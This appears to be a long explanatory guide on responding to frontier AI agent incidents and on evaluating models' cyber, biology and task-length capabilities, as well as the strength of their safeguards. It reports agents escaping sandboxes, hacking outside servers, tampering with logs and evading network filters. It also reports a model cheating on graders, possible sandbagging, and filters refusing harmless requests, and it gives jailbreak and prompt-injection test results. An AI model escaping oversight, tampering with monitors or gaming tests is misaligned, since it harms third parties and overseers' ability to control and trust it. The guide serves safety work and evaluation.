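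Monitors of this kind are themselves AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on AI to watch their models in test environments, because people cannot read so much material. Johnson reports that the joint guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. Under the third and fourth practices, operators should watch the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, according to National Law Review. An unexplained connection may expose an agent even if its written reasoning looks harmless.

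Operators should also place canaries, such as a false password that no legitimate task uses. Any attempt to use the password shows that an agent has gone out of bounds, without anyone having to interpret the agent's reasoning. Canaries work best where agents are likely to look, so they can supplement a monitor but not replace it.

The monitors also need protection. Agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt, so logs should be kept on a system the agents cannot reach. The guidance also tells operators to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the program that reads it.

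### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

The sixth practice is to automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents when a monitor finds a problem. A monitor that fails or shows signs of tampering should also be grounds for shutdown, because the agents would otherwise keep working unobserved.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep running for an hour, which is long for a system that devised a universal cheat in less than four hours. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test if nobody responds to an alert, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. The more important change is that doubt now leads to a pause, rather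 than to the run continuing as it did on 27 June.

A cautious rule will produce false alarms. If 20,000 runs take place each day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff will have to deal with two false alarms a day. This is tolerable if they can pause a run and resume it later from a saved state, but much less so if every stop destroys a week of work. Developers should build in the ability to pause and resume runs before they need it.

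Stopping an agent can conflict with preserving the evidence, because the quickest way to make a machine safe is often to erase it. The fifth practice is therefore for operators to preserve the weights, checkpoints, environments and logs as far as an investigation requires, including records of actions that the system blocked. These records matter more than in ordinary investigations because investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. According to ExecutiveGov, participants at a NIST workshop pointed out that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions.

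Investigating many agents at once is also hard. Wijk and colleagues needed AI tools to make sense of the transcripts, and according to ITWeb they concluded that nobody yet knows how to understand large groups of cooperating agents well. The guidance asks people to verify the key facts. It also recommends cross-checks with models from a different family than the one under investigation, because models from the same family might share the same blind spots.

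People also disagree about who should investigate. Critics cited by Johnson think developers rely too much on a few small non-profits and ask why they do not turn to established security firms. OpenAI did hire a security firm, CrowdStrike, which helped validate its findings, while METR and Redwood studied why the agents behaved as they did. An incident like this one calls for both kinds of expertise. The better objection is that OpenAI arranged both inquiries. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member federal body to investigate major incidents, without the power to regulate.

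### Pausing and restarting

In early July, OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after taking the compromised service offline. It had repaired the flaw it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. A day after the restart, agents had found another way to the internet and started a new board.

The seventh practice lists the checks an operator should make first, including replaying the incident against the strengthened controls. A replay would probably not have been enough in July, because the agents used a different flaw the second time. It can show that the old route is closed, but finding new routes takes a fresh attempt to break out, preferably by people who did not design the repair.

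Training had also changed the agents. While the first message board existed, OpenAI was training the agents that later built the second. Its later review found that this training had reinforced their habit of probing systems for shortcuts, which may have contributed to the July incident. Rebuilding the server would not remove that habit from the model's weights. The agencies advise rebuilding from verified copies, including copies of the weights, which may mean going back to a checkpoint from before the trouble began. That date would be hard to identify here, because agents posted the first message on 12 May but had already written an unexpected file to the service on 20 April.

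Careless further training can make the problem worse. Suppose the company penalises its coding agent whenever the agent's written reasoning mentions a message board. The agent may learn to avoid the board, or it may learn to use it without mentioning it. The guidance therefore calls for recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

After the second, larger incident, OpenAI stopped much more. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the model family and locked the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down a little-used checkpoint that the earlier shutdown had missed. Developers need a complete register of a model's copies to pause it quickly, just as they do to prevent theft.

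OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, partly because of Astra's cyber abilities. It resumed work in stages, starting with smaller training runs and placing new limits on each kind of work. By contrast, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning for several weeks.

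Anthropic's approach disrupts less because ordinary training can continue, but it works only if the company can tell which environments are risky. OpenAI's records give reason to doubt that a developer can. The near-miss of 8 May happened during a spreadsheet task, and the first message on the board came from an agent that needed a missing protein file. Neither task was related to hacking, but in both an agent with tools could not get something it needed, which could happen in almost any environment. Until a developer understands what went wrong, it is therefore safer to pause every agent with tools, whatever its task.

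OpenAI reached much the same conclusion in September. It paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and promised to resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted in August. The Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government sites.

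Taking the agencies' list and the experience of July together, an operator should be able to confirm the following before it restarts:

- The weights, software and tools come from copies that predate the incident or that someone has checked.
- The monitors, logs, network limits and stop mechanism all work when staff test them.
- The new controls catch a replay of the incident, and a separate team has looked for other ways out.
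- The operator has patched or reported every flaw that the agents exploited.
- A written record states what risk remains and who accepted it.

The agencies want runs to start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs to keep the work manageable, but a company should not reuse it after the model or its tools have changed much. Any on-call engineer should be able to stop a run, because a mistaken stop does little harm. Before a run restarts, the head of security should confirm the evidence and a senior executive should approve the restart. Neither should be the person whose deadline depends on the run.

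### Telling those affected

In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

The eighth practice addresses part of this problem. Under it, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those who were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. In the July case, this would include a customer of the cloud company Modal, because the agents used the customer's application as a base for the attack. The second practice's channel for outside reports could also help. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and if they had known whom to ask, the two companies might have made the connection before 20 July.

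However, Parnes is right that victims cannot count on these practices, because they are voluntary. A company that waits five weeks to tell a government about access to the government's health portal breaks no rule in them. Organisations should therefore prepare for incidents they did not cause. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests checking whether the incident plan covers a break-in by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers.

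The main difficulty is speed. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation from the May workshop, warns against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. That warning is reasonable for formal reports to a regulator, but a victim has to change its passwords long before the analysis is finished. The operator can telephone the victim the same day to say what the agent accessed and when, and send the explanation later. The presentation also warns that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond, and the failures of June and July support this.

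The ninth practice is to report incidents to governments. Operators first meet their legal duties, which may soon include a 72-hour reporting deadline for many companies in critical sectors, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). They then voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, including why the agent acted as it did. The tenth practice is to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

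According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. One part would deal with cyberattacks that involve AI systems. A second part, which NIST has not committed to writing, would deal with misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that may cause harm. This second part could matter most to victims, since an agent can do damage without breaching security in the usual sense. NIST also intends to review its guidance on logs and form a community where organisations can share lessons. Its plan sets no deadlines.

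Contracts can fill some of the gap sooner. Participants at the workshop asked for contracts between companies that supply AI and companies that use it to include clauses on incident notices, audit rights and evidence. Such contracts would not protect third parties whose servers an agent finds.

### A checklist for the coding agent

In the example, the three partners could turn the ten practices into the following list before the first run.

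| Practice | What to check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Each task runs on a new machine with no open connections; the agent may report that a task is impossible | The company builds the machines; the university checks its tasks |
| 2. Readiness | One telephone number works day and night, and the partners have practised a night call | The company runs the drill; the others take part |
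| 3. Monitoring | A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions; every sandbox contains a canary | The company; the laboratory monitors any machines of its own |
| 4. Secure monitors | The agent cannot reach the logs; the run stops if the monitor fails | The company; the second evaluator tries to fool the monitor |
| 5. Evidence | Staff save the checkpoint, machine and logs before they repair anything | Each partner for its own systems |
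| 6. Shutdown | The on-call engineer can suspend all runs of a checkpoint with one command | The company; the laboratory can disconnect its own copy |
| 7. Restart | The restart checks are complete and the partners have the company's written reasons | The head of security confirms; the chief executive approves |
| 8. Affected parties | Someone telephones the owner of any system the agent entered, on the same day | The company's head of security |
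| 9. Government | The company knows its legal deadlines | The company; the laboratory informs its own department |
| 10. The public | The partners have agreed who publishes an account and how soon | The company, after the partners have read it |

Suppose a student notices at two in the morning that the agent has left a note for other agents in a task folder. She can stop her own test, but training continues on the company's computers, so she calls the company's on-call engineer. The engineer suspends every run of that checkpoint unless he can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If he does not answer within 10 minutes, the system suspends the runs automatically.

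He then calls the head of security, or her deputy if she is away, and the laboratory's duty officer if the laboratory has a copy. If the first sign appears at the laboratory instead, its duty officer disconnects the copy at once, without asking permission, and then calls the company's engineer. The student's call also counts as the notice the university must give the company within 24 hours, so she does not have to write a report that night.

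## Measuring what the model can do

Once the coding agent runs in a closed sandbox, the company can test whether it reaches the threshold of working attacks on two of the ten programs. This kind of test is called a capability evaluation, and it measures what a model can do with good tools, enough time and no safeguards.

Successes are easier to interpret than failures. An agent that breaks into a program has shown it can, unless it cheated. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or an impossible task. Much of the work in an evaluation is ruling out these other explanations.

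### From checkpoint to score

Testers first choose a checkpoint and record its signed hash. The most capable checkpoint is usually the right choice, even if the company plans to release a less capable one, because staff may already be using the most capable one and someone could steal it.

To find out what a malicious user could do with the model, the testers use a helpful-only checkpoint and switch off the filters. They also need a high request limit, because a low one can leave them with too few runs for a reliable result, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Runs without safeguards need the strictest containment because the model may attack outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test of this kind.

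The next step is elicitation, meaning everything testers do to bring out a model's full ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that other testers can copy. METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses scaffolding software that suits it and fixes whatever causes spurious failures. It then runs the model on a larger, separate set of test tasks. If testers adjusted their tools on the test tasks, the tools would fit those tasks unusually well and the score would be too high.

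METR runs each test task six times because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but machines break and tasks need repair, so the process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

The testers also need to know how skilled people do on the same tasks. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours would give four hours. In the example, the company could ask three security specialists to attack the ten programs. If none of them can break into a program within a week, the agent's failure there is weak evidence that it would be useless to the gang.

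Afterwards, people read the transcripts, which record what the agent did. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several reviewers examine those runs before METR decides the score. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

The company repeats the evaluation after each substantial round of further training because, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out, a later version of the same model can be noticeably more capable. The company may also need new tasks. It chose flaws that became public after the agent's training data ended, but newer training data may describe those flaws, so the agent could remember an attack it was supposed to work out.

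### Why a low score may be wrong

AISI's tests show that a score can depend strongly on the test conditions. In its suite of narrow cyber tasks, which cover skills such as taking apart a program to see how it works, AISI allows a model 2.5 million tokens per task and gives it only simple scaffolding. It does this to compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that the token limit understates what the models can do. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and the best models were still making progress when they reached that limit.

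A fixed token limit is sensible for tracking a trend. But a developer should not compare a score measured under that limit with a safety threshold, because attackers don't have to keep to the limit. The gang in the company's scenario has money and could let the agent work for weeks. The company should therefore raise the limit until the score stops rising. If it runs out of money first, it should report the score as a lower bound.

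Transcripts often show why a run failed. Charnock and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can help testers tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on its abilities. The company could use the following table to sort its failed runs.

| What the transcript shows | Likely explanation | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declines the task | A safeguard is still active | Switch to a helpful-only checkpoint |
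| The agent stops in the middle of useful work | It ran out of tokens or time | Raise the limit and run the task again |
| The same command fails repeatedly | A tool or the test machine is broken | Repair it and repeat every affected run |
| The agent finds the flaw but submits its answer in the wrong form | The instructions are unclear | Rewrite the instructions and repeat the task |
| The agent works well and then gives up for no visible reason | It may have recognised the test and held back | Treat the result as doubtful |
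| The agent follows wrong ideas with working tools and tokens to spare | It probably lacks the ability | Let a second tester try to help it, then accept the failure |

Testers with deeper access can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score then rises sharply, the model was probably already close to having the ability, and someone who stole the weights could train it the same way. Such training takes more time and computing power than changing the instructions, so the company might reserve it for results just below the threshold.

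### A simulated attack on a company network

Single tasks test skills one at a time, but a real intruder has to combine them. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack.

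Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven unsuccessful attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, more than halfway.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, and the earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems.

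When an attack takes many steps, small changes in a model's reliability at each step greatly change how often it completes the attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of steps would finish 30% of its attempts (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30), and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish 60%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but it explains why a model can seem to go from harmless to dangerous within weeks. A developer should track both the number of completed attacks and the average number of steps completed, which gives earlier warning.

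The result shows that Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack on a small, weakly defended network once it was inside, but not that it could get into a well-defended one. AISI's range had no defenders and few of the usual security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI plans to address these limits with ranges that have active monitoring and response. OpenAI's trials of Astra have since provided some evidence about harder targets, but OpenAI ran those trials itself and they did not include an entire defended network.

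### What ten attempts can establish

It is tempting to conclude that the newer checkpoint was twice as good as the old one. However, ten attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate that range from a small sample, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 of 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%.

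Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude comparison, so it is better to test the difference directly. One checkpoint succeeded in six of 10 attempts and the other in three of 10. If both were equally capable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so these runs do not establish an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint, or up to eight billion tokens in all.

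The newer checkpoint was probably better, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not. A developer should act on that evidence without waiting for statistical proof, since wrongly assuming that a model has improved usually causes a few weeks' delay.

The same caution applies to a run of failures. An agent with a true success rate of 3% would still fail 100 independent attempts in a row about 4.8% of the time (0.97^100), so 100 failures are consistent with a true rate of nearly 3%. An attacker may also be able to make 100 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

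| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 11% (lower end of the interval for 3 of 10) | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Often they aren't, because an agent that lacks a piece of knowledge the task requires will fail every time. METR found that on tasks of one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third. Its average success rate is then 50%, and the formula gives a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Its actual chance on a randomly chosen task is only about 67%, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it always fails. A defended network may also shut out an attacker after one conspicuous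 failure, although a gang with no particular target can move on to another victim.

The company must take this into account when it applies its threshold of two programs out of ten. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of breaking into each program on each attempt. If the company tries each program once, the agent will break into fewer than two about 38% of the time, and the company may wrongly conclude that no protections are necessary. If it tries each program six times and counts a program as broken if any attempt works, the agent will almost certainly reach the threshold. But an agent with only a 3% chance per attempt would also reach it about half the time. The six-attempt rule better reflects the threat from a patient gang, and the company should adopt it before seeing any results.

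### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

A model that answers difficult questions about biology may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. A trial can test this directly by comparing how beginners perform with and without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI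 tools. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The main measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that the models hindered people, and the trial does not rule out that they helped. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

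Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of people without models and 40% of those with them would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

People with models did somewhat better on intermediate results. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and those with models finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would be. Still, the models probably gave modest help.

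Elicitation was a problem in this study too. The participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and novices may not have been able to spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A trained biologist, or a novice who had practised with the models for months, might have got more help from them.

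The trial's results therefore apply to beginners using models from mid-2025, which are now well over a year old. They do not give an upper limit for today's models or show whether a model would help a team of specialists. The trial also did not test whether novices could obtain materials and set up a laboratory, because the researchers supplied both. A developer cannot cite the trial to show that a new model is safe. The main lesson for developers is that a high score on written biology questions does not by itself establish that a model helps people in a laboratory.

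The trial also shows a good way to correct a test without favouring one result. After it ended, the researchers found that the success criterion for virus production was too strict for the materials they had supplied. They lowered it before they knew which samples came from which group, so they could not choose a criterion to get the result they wanted. A company that finds a fault in its own test could likewise ask someone who has not seen the model's scores to fix it.

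### Task length

METR expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task that METR expects the model to complete with a given reliability. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The model cannot necessarily do everything a person does in two hours, because nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

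To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. One way to write the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon depends heavily on the reliability one asks for. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. These figures imply a *b* of about 0.6 and a success rate of about 56% on eight-hour tasks.

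The company decided that its agent needs new protections once it can complete eight-hour tasks, with an alarm at 5.7 hours. It must now specify the success rate required on those tasks, because a model like Opus 4.6 would be over the threshold at a 50% success rate but far below it at 80%. For a safety threshold, 50% is the better choice because an attacker can try again after a failure.

Time-horizon estimates are also uncertain. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. An agent with the same result would fall below the company's eight-hour threshold, even though its true horizon could be well above it. The company could compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold, which would be cautious but would often delay harmless models. Alternatively, it could add more long tasks to narrow the interval.

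The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models were the same. A doubling of the time horizon also does not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer that assumes regular doublings when setting its alarm should check that assumption for the range of task lengths its threshold covers.

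#### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In its provisional answers to one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

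METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every case of cheating as a failure may understate its ability. Counting these cases as successes credits the model with work it never did. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work. If a developer's threshold were 50 hours, the way cheating is counted would by itself determine whether Sol had reached it.

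METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on OpenAI's results from other benchmarks and on the general trend to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement was reasonable, but METR could not have reached it from the time-horizon test alone.

Testers can partly avoid the problem by fixing the faults that allow cheating and rerunning the affected tasks. METR thinks the wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat, so clear rules may help. The cheating is still worth recording, because a model that finds the grader's secrets has shown some skill at finding security flaws, which is what the company in the example wants to measure.

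#### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark most of them. The work in most jobs is less self-contained and harder to mark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models.

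Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that task-length charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. After adjusting for unclear requests and broken tools, he calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times his figure for OpenAI.

Part of this gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task, whereas an employee who knows the project might finish it in as little as a tenth of the time. Correcting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of about a factor of three. Naam is probably right that untidy work accounts for some of the rest. His objection is a serious one for anyone who uses a horizon to predict how quickly AI will automate research, but it matters less for the company's question. An attack program either works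 or fails, so an agent can check its own progress, much as it can in a benchmark.

### Faulty tests

A score also depends on whether the program that marks the answers does so correctly. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of coding ability, is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct solution should pass. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in leading models' training data, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

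Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less able than it is, while problems it remembers make it look more able. These two errors do not necessarily cancel out. If the tests for all 82 faulty problems rejected every ordinary correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model that scored higher might be remembering the particular solutions that those tests accept.

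The audit examined problems that models often failed. This was a sensible way to find tests that are too strict but a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because wrong answers that pass would mostly be among the problems that models seemed to solve. The 59.4% figure also does not apply to the other 362 problems. A company that audits its own tests should therefore check a random sample of successes as well as failures.

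Even careful organisations make mistakes. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its published horizons. Its analysis code is public, so outsiders can look for such errors.

In the example, a specialist should carry out a known attack on each of the ten programs before the agent sees them. If the grading program doesn't register the attack, the company repairs the grading program. The specialist should then submit an attack that doesn't work, to check that the grading program rejects it.

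### Tests that models outgrow

Even a test without errors becomes useless once models pass all of it. On AISI's narrow cyber suite, only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. Within the 2.5 million tokens AISI allows, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate a horizon. METR has the same problem and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used until the autumn.

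A test with a ceiling can still show that a model is below a threshold, as long as the threshold is well within the range the test measures. Once a model solves nearly every problem, its score is only a lower bound on its ability, and the developer can no longer use it to argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The developer must then find a harder test or assume that the model has reached the threshold.

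Harder tests take a lot of work to create. If a testing group wants 100 new tasks of 40 hours each and has three specialists attempt each one, the attempts take 12,000 hours, or about six years of work for one person, before anyone has tested a model. By the time the tasks are ready, they may also be too easy for the latest models.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), argues that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

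Such tasks leave more room for models to improve, but people have to mark them, which is slower and less consistent than an automatic test. At least two people should mark each answer independently, without knowing whether a person or a model produced it. The company does not yet need such tasks, because a break-in is easy to verify, but it should have harder programs in reserve. If the agent breaks into nine of the ten programs at its first test, the company will know that protections are necessary, but it will have almost no way to measure how much more capable the next checkpoint is.

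## Testing the safeguards and the model's own conduct

Capability evaluations show what someone who stole the weights could do, so they can overstate how much help an ordinary customer could get. In late 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. AISI had predicted that no model released that year would break in, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had tested a version without the public model's guardrails against cyberattacks, so a criminal with a normal account might have got much less help.

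Before anyone outside uses a model, its developer has to test whether people can get harmful help despite the safeguards, and whether the model behaves acceptably when nobody asks it to do harm. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, an agent that always refuses to help criminals may still break into a stranger's server while repairing a customer's code.

### Planning an attack on the safeguards

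Red-teamers begin with a list of forbidden tasks based on the threat the developer has described. For the coding agent, the list would include finding an exploitable flaw in a water utility's control software, because the gang cannot do that alone. The testers also write harmless requests that look similar, such as repairing a memory error in flood-forecasting code. Without these, a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

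The testers then decide how many people take part, how skilled they are, how long they have and how many attempts they may make. They also decide what counts as a success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes scoring answers by whether they could meaningfully help with the harmful request, so a willing but useless reply does not count.

OpenAI tested Astra's refusals in two ways. First, it used a fixed set of hostile prompts that other models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacking model whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training, which helped show whether Astra's refusals extended beyond familiar attacks. Second, OpenAI used attackers that converse with Astra and adapt their approach to its answers. Each attacker gets a set number of attempts, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

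An attacker who tries many times can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. OpenAI tested Astra internally against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, and found that it resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attack independently has a 0.21% chance of working, someone who plants 1,000 of them has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

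Gray Swan, an outside firm that specialises in such attacks, tried 1,810 of them on agents that were writing code or using computers and other tools. The attacks aimed to make the agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments. Given 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker would succeed in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan selected the attacks from contests held earlier in the year, so the results do not show how well Astra would resist new kinds of attack.

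The most useful jailbreak for an attacker is a universal one, a single method that gets around a model's refusals on almost any forbidden subject. In December 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's testers needed several hours to find one, up from minutes for the previous generation of models, but that they could still get past every system they tested. For GPT-5.5, they took six hours to develop a method that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to the news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A configuration problem then kept AISI from checking OpenAI's fix.

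Six hours of expert work would deter a casual user but not the gang. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes. Expert hours may also become a poor measure of effort, because AISI introduced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks in February 2026. A developer therefore has to notice when people are using one and block it quickly. The testers who found it should then try again on the exact version customers will get.

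The developer should test each layer of protection separately and then all of them together. OpenAI's jailbreak tests measure only one layer because it ran them on the model alone, without the classifiers that screen requests in the public product. Those classifiers would not prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might, but AISI examined this method in openly available protein models and found that the protection may not survive further training.

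### Harmless requests that the safeguards refuse

Safeguards can also block the people they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it ran into the guardrails of leading US models and turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Analysing an attack involves much of the same code and vocabulary as carrying one out, so a filter that checks only the request cannot easily tell them apart.

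Suppose the company tries two filters on 40 forbidden tasks and 400 harmless requests. With the ordinary filter, experts get useful help on six forbidden tasks (15%) within the time allowed, and the agent refuses four harmless requests (1%). With the strict filter, the experts get useful help on only two forbidden tasks (5%), but the agent refuses 32 harmless requests (8%). If the laboratory's staff send 500 harmless requests a day, the ordinary filter will interrupt them about five times a day and the strict one about 40 times. After a week of 40 interruptions a day, some staff will probably switch to another model.

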